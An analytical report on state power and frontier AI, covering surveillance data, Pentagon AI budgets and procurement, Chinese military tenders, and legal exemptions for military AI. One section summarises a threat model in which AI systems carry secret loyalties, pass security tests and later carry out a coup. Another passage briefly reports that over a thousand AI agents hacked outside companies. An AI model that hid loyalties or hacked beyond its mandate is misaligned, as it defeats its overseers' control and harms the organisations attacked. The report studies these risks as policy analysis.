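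Yang calls the likely mechanism "algorithm spillover" in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022). SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, suggests in *Has Access to Government Data Given China's AI Firms an Innovation Edge?* that government data could also shape AI in health care, education and basic science.

### Whether this carries over to frontier models

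Beraja and colleagues call new facial-recognition software "frontier innovation", by which they mean new products in an advanced field, and they concede that most of these are small inventions. They did not study general-purpose models, and there are good reasons to doubt that the same mechanism drives their development.

Facial-recognition firms need video of millions of faces from many angles, which they can hardly get except from police cameras. Language models learn mainly from web pages, books and computer code, which companies can collect or license without a police contract. Language-model developers also rely mostly on private investors and paying customers. If every police force stopped buying language models, these companies would still have nearly all of their reasons to train new ones.

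Spillovers between commercial and government uses probably exist for language models too, but they mostly run from companies to governments. A security agency adapts a model that a company trained for office workers and programmers, and so gains a tool for control without having driven its development.

Political control may also hold language models back. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) presents China's prospects in AI as a trade-off between the data gained from surveillance and the damage censorship does to creative research. Language models probably benefit less from surveillance data and suffer more from censorship, because they learn from text, and text is what censors remove. The damage has not been crippling, since the gap between Chinese and American models has become narrow.

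Government data could still matter for specialised models. In March 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had built a ChatGPT-like model from intercepted Palestinian communications. No company could have collected that data on its own. But the model was adapted for one army's purposes, and it doesn't show that surveillance data advances the most capable general models.

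### Replacing the people a leader needs

In selectorate theory, even a dictator needs generals, police chiefs and officials to stay in power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this need, in established democracies as well as dictatorships. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and civil servants can leak a plan or ignore an order, but AI systems that do their jobs might not resist in these ways.

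They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally and not to the law.
- The head of an AI project builds secret loyalties into its systems. Military robots might pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
- A few people in a company or government get exclusive access to AI that is far better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

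In the theory's terms, the winning coalition W would shrink towards zero. AI could also make the leader less dependent on taxpayers. If machines produced most of a country's wealth, the government's income would resemble oil revenue, which it can collect whether or not citizens are free and educated. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's findings on oil and aid suggest such governments would be more likely to respond to unrest with repression. However, this is an analogy, and no country has yet tested it.

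Surveillance is the part of the argument with the most evidence today. Etzioni, in *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy*, cites Yuval Noah Harari's point that total surveillance used to require vast numbers of informants, and writes that AI now does this "for pennies". Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, warn of authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people, and list a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among AI's existential risks.

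Etzioni cites *AI-tocracy* to support his claim about a coalition of zero, but its results are more modest. Facial recognition weakened the link between weather and unrest by a quarter. After buying it, police departments hired fewer people, but a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks, where officers can act on what the software finds. The systems reduced the number of people the state needed and changed their jobs, but did not replace the police.

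The larger argument faces several objections. Generals would notice that they were about to become unnecessary, and if Weeks is right about their independent power, they could act before it happened. Secret loyalties would get around this only if inspectors failed to find them. An army of machines would also need fuel, spare parts and repairs, so people could stop it until machines did that work too. Finally, a leader would have to trust the systems, and a cautious one might hesitate to put AI agents in charge of their own security after more than a thousand similar agents hacked outside companies in July 2026.

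The argument also gives leaders a reason to want oversight. If the head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into military systems, a president who bought those systems without inspecting them would be taking a personal risk. Davidson and his co-authors recommend audits for secret loyalties, stronger government oversight of frontier projects and several independent suppliers for critical systems. A leader who cares only about staying in office could support all of these if the inspectors reported to him. Such oversight would be closed, and the public might learn nothing from it.

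### Language models as censors and informants

Unlike cameras, language models can help states monitor what people write. When the US National Security Agency collected telephone records in bulk, its analysts could examine only a small part of them. A language model can sort and summarise millions of messages and recognise complaints that contain no banned words.

There are signs that people in China use language models for censorship. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for a model that would flag politically sensitive posts, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. Its latest entries were from December 2024. The dataset mentioned "public opinion work", a phrase that usually refers to government censorship and propaganda, but TechCrunch could not tell who had built it. China also censors through its rules for generative AI, which require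 companies to uphold "core socialist values".

In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, apparently in China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug and advertise a social media monitoring tool. The users claimed that the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI described accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies that had asked for help with proposals for large-scale monitoring. OpenAI is an unusually direct source because it can see what its users type, but it also benefits when Washington sees China as a threat. These cases are evidence of demand for commercial American models for surveillance, but not of a state project to train a model.

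Democracies use AI for surveillance as well. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support for Hamas. It is unclear how much this relied on language models. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance, so at least one company took the possibility seriously, but the refusal isn't evidence of what officials had planned.

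Foreign students can't vote in American elections, and most Palestinians in the occupied territories can't vote in Israeli ones. Selectorate theory suggests that democratic governments will watch people who can't vote most closely, since they can't punish a leader at the polls. Two cases don't establish a pattern, and Britain is a counterexample, because its police use live facial recognition cameras that scan voters and non-voters alike. The Home Office openly promotes the technology as a way to catch "high-harm offenders". *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI systems enable authoritarianism, cites the Home Office's publications on live facial recognition alongside material on predictive policing in Xinjiang.

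## What governments pay for, and what slows them

The US government spends little on frontier AI compared with what companies invest, although it should be paying for a good part of the development if state leaders are driving it. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that allow it to pay each company up to $200 million, but it may end up paying much less. The figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

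For fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027), the Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and for joint command and control, the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. This combined heading is the closest thing to a yearly Pentagon AI budget. Of the total, $46 billion is for AI infrastructure that the government would own. The other $12.5 billion includes $6.8 billion to build commercial AI and the department's own AI into military systems, according to Mondaq's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*.

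Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. The Financial Times compiled that figure, and Tom's Hardware reported it in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

| Money | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with four AI companies, July 2025 | Up to $0.8 billion in total | Signed |
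| AI and joint command and control without the infrastructure, fiscal 2027 | $12.5 billion | Requested |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure, fiscal 2027 | $46 billion | Requested, not granted |
| Investment by four US companies, 2026 | About $725 billion | Planned |

The infrastructure request equals about 6% of the four companies' planned investment (46 ÷ 725 = 0.063), and the July 2025 agreements equal about 0.1%.

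The 6% is only a rough guide to scale. The Pentagon can't spend the $46 billion unless Congress agrees, while the companies can spend their own revenue and loans without such approval. The $46 billion would also cover several years, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, so the share for a single year would be lower. But the companies' figure includes ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses, so it overstates private investment in AI.

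### What the $46 billion would buy

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, complains in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) that its units buy AI chips in scattered, disconnected clusters. It wants to replace these with a shared system. The budget would pay for a central backbone, computing centres near military commands at home and abroad, and containers of computers for units in the field. Some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and run.

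Other budget documents describe a $29.5 billion plan called the AI Arsenal initiative, which is probably part of the same request. The plan is to build data centres secure enough for classified work and fill them with advanced chips. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the whole federal government would benefit (*DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*).

This is the closest the public record comes to an American government developing frontier AI itself. The plan includes a "strategic training core", and with tens of billions of dollars' worth of computers, the Pentagon could probably train very large models. But it doesn't state what it would train. The training could consist of adapting a company's finished model to military data, which takes far less computing power than building a frontier model from scratch.

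The budget request includes a separate $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" with no public details, so citizens can see what the programme would cost but not what it would do. A further $500 million would go to projects that use AI in areas such as cyber operations, intelligence reports and maintenance.

### Whether Congress granted the money

Federal agencies can't spend money that Congress has not approved. Most defence money is discretionary, meaning Congress grants it in yearly spending bills, which usually need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Reconciliation is a special procedure that needs only a simple majority. The administration put $350 billion of its $1.45 trillion defence request into a reconciliation package, including the whole $46 billion for AI infrastructure. Republicans could therefore have passed the package without any Democratic votes.

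They hadn't done so by early December 2026. Senator Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee on defence spending, expressed doubts as soon as the request came out in April, according to the Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*. By June, the senators who write spending bills were playing down the chances of another defence reconciliation bill, *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported. The House Appropriations Committee called the administration's approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk.

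In August, senior Pentagon officials lobbied Republican senators at a closed briefing that included classified material. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told the senators that the United States had to spend heavily on AI to keep its advantage. The officials excluded Democrats, according to an Axios report summarised in *Pentagon seeks 4th budget reconciliation package on military funds* (Gökmen, 2026).

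The Senate Appropriations Committee's own defence bill, published in November, moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget, according to the committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. New munitions contracts and the Golden Dome missile defence system take up about $50 billion of this. That leaves at most $19 billion for everything else, so the bill can't contain the full $46 billion for AI infrastructure. Among the other large items, MeriTalk mentions drones and satellites but no government-owned AI data centres.

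President Trump called again for the full $350 billion on 12 November, but *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) found it unclear whether enough Republicans supported it. On 5 December, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Congress to "empower American companies to leapfrog in superintelligence or risk peril", according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. The same day, White House budget director Russell Vought gave up on reconciliation for the coming year, Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reported. He still hoped to reach the total by other routes. That will be harder from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump calls for $1.5 trillion for the US military*.

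The regular budget was also late. Congress had passed no spending bill for fiscal 2027 when the year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, and a stopgap law kept agencies running until 11 December. Stopgap laws mostly continue spending at the previous year's level, which leaves new programmes without money. The sovereign AI line in the Pentagon's procurement budget had received no money in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. The White House had issued two AI directives within two weeks around the start of June. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, ranks them among the most ambitious in American history, but directives don't provide the money to build data centres.

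None of this means that Congress wants to restrain military AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to one-time funding because companies won't build factories without steady orders. It recommends about $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request. House members added a requirement to scrutinise proposed data centres on military bases, according to Picon's *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (2026). But a later Congress could approve the same AI infrastructure in an ordinary bill.

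Reconciliation had also worked a year earlier, when a 2025 law gave the Pentagon $152.4 billion. The department had committed 97.5% of that money by the end of September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hurst*. The Senate committee complained that it had committed only 50% almost a year after the law passed. If both figures are right, the Pentagon committed nearly half of the money in a few months, so it can commit funds quickly once Congress has approved them.

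### AI models on military networks

While the infrastructure request stalled, the Pentagon gave its staff access to commercial models. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website where military and civilian employees can use several companies' AI models. The site started with Google's Gemini, then added xAI's models and, in February 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT. More than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months (Edwards 2026: *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*).

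MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that up to 2 million people a week were using it by September, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He said about 80,000 people across the department used AI before the launch. Stanley is responsible for the programme, and his figures measure how many people used the site, not how much it improved their work.

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Some make models, while others supply chips or cloud computing. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for networks that carry secret and more sensitive information. The Pentagon wants the AI to combine data, give commanders a clearer picture of events and help them make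 decisions.

These agreements make the state a customer. The companies had trained their models for the general market before the Pentagon put them on its networks. Stanley said he wanted to "harness" the companies' commercial lead.

The agreements of July 2025 are harder to classify. They were "other transaction agreements", a flexible type of contract that Congress allows for research, prototypes and follow-on production, so formally the Pentagon was paying for development. But GAO describes their purpose as faster adoption of advanced AI across the department, and even the full $800 million would be a tiny part of what the companies spend. The money could pay for military versions of a model and for engineers to connect it to military data, but it is very unlikely that any company's decision to train its next general model depended on it.

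GAO's figures for the whole industry support the same conclusion. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and corporate investment in AI exceeded $250 billion that year. Congress had recently approved about $1.7 billion for AI across the federal government. The spending premise requires that government orders change what companies train, and spending on this scale is weak evidence that they do. A small customer can still influence companies that expect much larger orders later or want friendly treatment from regulators. Hegseth's appeal in December suggests that he would like to pay for development itself, but Congress had not given him the means to do so.

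### What slows the purchases

GAO's review is the most detailed public account of what goes wrong when federal agencies buy AI. From October 2024 to April 2026, GAO auditors studied 13 purchases: four each by the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, three by the Department of Veterans Affairs, and two by the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. They chose the Pentagon purchases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. They read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials in charge, as well as staff at the Department of Commerce.

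The auditors picked varied cases rather than a random sample, so their results can't show how common each problem is across the government. Many of the 13 systems also use older AI, such as software that finds possible targets in satellite images. The contracts date from September 2018 to February 2025, before most of the large agreements with frontier companies. Still, officials at all five agencies reported the same six kinds of difficulty, including contracting rules, a lack of experts, data rights and prices.

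**Contracting rules.** Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook meant to keep buying fair and competitive. Leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that a contract under these rules can take two years to award, by which time the product is no longer new. Agencies can avoid the delay by adding an order to an existing contract, but they may lose control over the terms. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, did this to meet a deadline for an AI tool that helps towns plan for disasters, and it could not make the supplier test the tool after the purchase.

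Other transaction agreements avoid most of these rules too, and GAO has warned that they can reduce accountability and transparency. In 2025 the Trump administration also ordered agencies to buy commercial products wherever possible and began to rewrite the procurement rules. So a determined government can reduce how much these rules slow it down, with some loss of public oversight.

An agency needs data scientists and software engineers to judge which product is best, and every agency in the review was short of them. Officials at Veterans Affairs struggled to decide how to compare bids for a system that assesses benefit claims. At Homeland Security, the shortage delayed work on a tool for detecting cyberattacks. The agencies also weren't learning from one another, because none of the four that made the purchases required its staff to record what had gone wrong. GAO recommended that they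 require this, and all four agreed.

**Security clearances.** Engineers need a clearance to work on a classified network. The checks often take months, and the government rarely clears non-citizens, which excludes many of the best AI researchers. The buildings need approval as well, which is why the AI Arsenal plan calls for specially secured data centres. Moving a new model and the people who maintain it onto a secret network therefore takes longer than releasing the model to the public, which a company can do in a day.

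The Pentagon needs the same chips as the technology companies, which order far more of them. It also needs electricity, which the Army treats as the scarcer resource. The Army has offered companies long leases on land at nine bases, but only for power plants or for data centres with their own power supply, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Bị người dân khắp nơi xua đuổi* ("Driven Away by Residents Everywhere"). Companies have a reason to accept, because many towns oppose data centres over noise and electricity bills. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, stopped accepting new applications for a year.

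**Dependence on suppliers.** A government that buys AI depends on the supplier's prices and terms. Suppliers proposed AI licences for a new Army combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle a year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet, and the Army refused. FEMA bought a system that assesses storm damage from aerial images without securing the right to share the results with other agencies. A supplier can also object to how the government uses its product. If the dispute ends the relationship, the government must find a replacement, as the Pentagon had to when it decided to remove Claude from its systems.

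The Pentagon hopes to avoid relying on any single company, and the eight agreements of May 2026 give it some choice. An official at the General Services Administration gave GAO another reason not to commit too early, comparing today's AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s, when an agency could easily have tied itself to AltaVista just before Google overtook it.

The Pentagon put speed first with Project Maven, a system that looks for targets in images, and funded it before anyone had written down exactly what it should do. It got the technology quickly, but officials couldn't hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries because the contracts lacked clear requirements. Officials have since added performance targets. The programme survived, and GAO now cites it as an example other agencies could learn from. By contrast, agencies had retired three of the 13 systems by February 2026.

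### Why money alone doesn't change an army

The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a general explanation for these delays in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to his adoption-capacity theory, a military needs money and the ability to reorganise to use an innovation well. An innovation costs less if it comes from the commercial market and has many buyers. Horowitz calls the ability to reorganise "organisational capital", and militaries have more of it if they define their purpose broadly, spend on experiments and have not had decades to settle into fixed habits.

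Three examples show why he separates financial cost from organisational change. Aircraft carriers need both a lot of money and a navy that can completely change how it fights, so few countries have mastered them. Nuclear weapons are very expensive, but a state can add them to its forces with less reorganisation. Suicide bombing is cheap, yet older armed groups with established methods were slower to adopt it than new ones.

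The theory makes different predictions for three things a leader might want from frontier AI. Access to a commercial model is cheap by military standards, so many governments should be able to buy it quickly. Using the model to change how an army plans and fights takes organisational capital, so this use should spread slowly and unevenly. Training a new frontier model takes rare skills and a lot of money, so very few governments should try.

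American experience fits Horowitz's theory fairly well. The number of people using AI at the Pentagon grew about 25-fold in less than a year, from roughly 80,000 to 2 million. But officials still struggled to test AI and write contracts for it, and the plan for government-owned infrastructure had no funding. This doesn't prove the theory, which Horowitz based on weapons and methods that armies had to learn to use. People need less training to use a chatbot, and future AI agents could do some of the skilled work that agencies lack people for, which might weaken one of the constraints on AI adoption.

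### What Chinese tenders show

China's military publishes some of its purchases. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes won the most contracts, but nearly three-quarters of the suppliers that won more than one were newer types of vendor with no reported state ownership.

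The notices suggest that China's military, like the Pentagon, gets much of its AI from outside suppliers, and that Beijing wants more companies to work for it. Most of these contracts are for particular systems or services, so they are better evidence that the state buys and adapts AI than that it trains frontier models.

Published notices are incomplete, though. The military doesn't publish its most secret purchases, and a state laboratory that trained its own model would not need a tender. Contract notices also don't show whether the product arrived, worked or reached soldiers. Researchers can therefore use the notices to show that some purchases took place, but not to estimate China's total military spending on AI or to rule out a secret frontier project.

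Limited access to chips may slow AI development more in China than in the United States. *Silicon Twist* (2022), an earlier study from the same centre, found 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchase records from 2020, nearly all designed by American companies. US export controls have since made such chips harder to get. The controls slow private Chinese developers as well as the military, whereas most of the obstacles in the United States affect only the government as a buyer. Chinese companies have still come close to matching American models.

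### Whether a leader could compel companies

A president who finds the budget process too slow might try to use the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the government compel companies and control supplies, but also encourage production with loans, grants and promises to buy.

The Pentagon's 2027 request uses only these incentives. It asks for about $30 billion under the Act for loans, purchase commitments and other agreements to increase the supply of missiles, metal parts, batteries, specialised chips and critical minerals. The list doesn't include AI models. The whole sum is in the reconciliation package, which Congress hasn't passed.

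Compelling companies to supply the government would remove only some of the obstacles. A compulsory defence order can take priority over a company's other orders, but the government still has to pay for it with money from Congress. The Pentagon might be able to use the Act to get a company's existing model or a delivery of chips. The Act would be much less useful for making researchers invent something, since they can resign, and it wouldn't give agencies the experts to test what they receive.

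Hastings-Woodhouse describes a disputed power to cut off rival projects' chips. This is a more serious possibility because it would let the state drive development without spending much public money, though no president is publicly known to have used the power this way. President Biden used the Defense Production Act for oversight instead, as the legal basis for requiring AI companies to report their safety tests under Executive Order 14110.

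Another reply, which is correct, is that slow government purchasing does not slow the companies. This weakens the case that state leaders drive frontier AI. In 2026 the Pentagon's largest AI request went unfunded, while four companies went ahead with investments more than fifteen times as large and their models improved. Government spending can't be the cause if that development escapes regulation, so the cause must be mainly what governments fail to require of companies.

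Leaders can also speed up private development without buying anything. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to shorten the approval process for AI data centres and open federal land to them, and Biden had offered federal land before him. Cowan, writing on the personal blog *The Soldier's Servant*, concludes from such orders that data centres are military technology and that the government, rather than the public, asked for them. The orders support the weaker half of the spending premise, that leaders try to speed up AI. They don't show that the government created the demand, because the companies already wanted to build and had millions of paying customers. A data centre that a company built only because the state had asked for it would be stronger evidence.

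## Laws that exempt military and intelligence AI

A government can decide which laws apply to a technology even if it funds little of it. If national security status frees frontier AI from regulation, the exemptions should appear in the texts that regulate AI. Texts from the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and China all exclude at least some military AI, but the exemptions differ in scope.

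### What the four clauses leave out

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of who does the work, so it covers private contractors as well as defence ministries. The article also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged.

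The exemption applies only to AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military or national security purposes. According to the Act's explanatory preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes stays under the Act, although an army may still use it for exempt purposes. If the army lends its own system to the police, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use, because law enforcement isn't exempt. The exemption also covers only AI systems, meaning finished products, and doesn't mention general-purpose models, the trained software inside them. A nearby exemption for scientific research mentions both.

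The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence from the treaty. It also lets a state choose not to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that the state still respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. This condition adds little, since those obligations already bind the state. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories, including three Council members, have ratified it.

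An April 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. The memo doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system. Federal law defines these systems mainly by function, such as intelligence, command of military forces or control of a weapon, but also includes systems that handle classified information. Routine business such as payroll doesn't count, so the memo normally covers a Pentagon tool that sorts job applications but not one that sorts targets. The memo also exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from publishing a yearly list of their AI uses, as other agencies must.

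China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China (Article 2). They have no specific military exemption, but they exclude military models along with any others that companies, universities and other bodies develop or use without offering them to the public. The armed forces may have separate rules. For example, the Data Security Law leaves military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

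### Law that still binds armies and spies

A military system that is exempt from AI regulation must still comply with the laws of war. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that these rules also apply to autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns that the rules are hard to follow if nobody can predict or limit what a weapon will do.

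Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state to check whether the law would forbid a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. China and Britain have joined the protocol. The United States hasn't, but Pentagon policy requires a similar legal review. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. A system that chooses targets would need a review, but a language model that only summarises intelligence might not, even if a commander orders a strike because of its summary.

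Governments can also decide how long a review takes. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing these weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

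The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits surveillance. It forbids unreasonable searches and has no exception for national security. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected the Nixon administration's claim that national security allowed it to wiretap domestic groups without a warrant. Congress later set up a special court to approve wiretaps for foreign intelligence. An illegal search is still illegal if a language model reads the results. But these laws mainly restrict how agencies collect information. They put much weaker limits on what an agency may do with data it already holds or buys from a data broker, and language models make that data far more useful.

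People who suspect that an agency is watching them also struggle to sue. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they couldn't show that they were being watched or certainly would be. European courts have been more willing to rule on surveillance programmes. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security when it orders phone companies to hand over data. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's earlier system for intercepting communications in bulk had violated the right to privacy. Neither case was about AI, but both show that courts can limit a secret programme despite a national security defence.

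### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack. It does require that the weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ..." and that they pass realistic tests.

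Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before development and again before troops receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that protect a ship against a sudden missile attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 version as the rule. Tan (2026) argues for an update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

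In April 2026, without telling the public, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. Bloomberg obtained the text, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which humans initiate each action to systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor it, and says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

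The new doctrine isn't classified, but the latest version the public can read dates from 2018. This supports the secrecy premise more than the exemption premise, since the Pentagon needed no exemption to withhold the new version. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI are even weaker than the directive, because they come from a memo that a government auditor describes as "not a department instruction" in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

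### The 2024 list of forbidden uses and its replacement

President Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI in October 2024. Among other things, he directed the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, according to RAND's *The White House's Big Vision of AI Safety* (2024). The list of forbidden uses was in a companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. It barred agencies from using AI to:

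- track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights, such as free speech
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone
- infer someone's emotions, with narrow exceptions
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and human oversight
- remove humans from decisions that are critical to a president's use of nuclear weapons

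The list no longer applies, because on 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 doesn't name the Framework, but the Framework was the best-known part of that guidance. The new memorandum forbids national security agencies to develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance".

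The two lists overlap less than they seem to. Trump's list bans unlawful surveillance, which was already illegal, whereas Biden's restricted some uses that might otherwise be legal, such as inferring emotions. Trump also ordered a classified annex and a new policy for AI in national security systems, both due within 90 days. The policy should be consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". Officials could restore the old bans in either document, but citizens would have no way to know about any in the annex.

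One of the bans on AI use has some backing in statute. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not undermine the principle of human control over a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is short and general, but a president can't revoke it with a memorandum.

Experts disagree about how much the June memorandum changed. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Nguyen and Horowitz are more positive about the memorandum's content in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who has worked at the Pentagon, sees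 more continuity than change because both presidents made human commanders responsible for how they use AI, but he doubts whether people will trust this White House to follow its own text. Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, says it is still unresolved whether companies, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide which uses are lawful.

### Who can enforce and change each rule

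| Rule | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, national authorities and courts, but only for AI within its scope | The European Parliament and the member governments, on a proposal from the Commission |
| Council of Europe treaty | No court of its own; member states report to one another | The states that have joined it |
| OMB memo M-25-21 | OMB and officials inside each agency | OMB |
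| China's generative AI measures | The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | The same bodies |
| Laws of war | Military and civilian courts, and sometimes international courts | States, by treaty and practice |
| US constitutional and surveillance law | Courts, if someone can show harm | Congress for statutes; a constitutional amendment for the Fourth Amendment |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | The Pentagon's leaders |
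| Trump's June 2026 memorandum | The president and agency heads | The president |

The directive and both presidents' memorandums are internal rules. The White House memorandum of June 2026 includes the usual clause stating that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. A future president could restore Biden's list in a day, and a later president could remove it again.

Congress could turn internal rules into regulation. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Such provisions are binding only if the bill becomes law, and in late October the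 Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include firm limits in the final text (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

### One model for the public and an army

Suppose a company trains a large general model, sells it to the public as a chatbot and supplies it to an army that uses it to plan attacks. The table shows which rules would apply in each jurisdiction, and what would change if the company had built the model only for the army.

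| Rules | Model sold to the public | The army's use of the same model | Model built only for the army |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Apply to the company | The company's duties for the public model remain | Disputable |
| EU duties on finished AI products | Apply, depending on the product | The army's version is exempt | Exempt |
| US rules for military AI | Don't apply | Apply; Directive 3000.09 only if the model is part of a weapon | Apply in the same way |
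| China's generative AI measures | Apply | Don't apply | Don't apply |
| Laws of war | Don't govern ordinary civilian use | Apply | Apply to its use |

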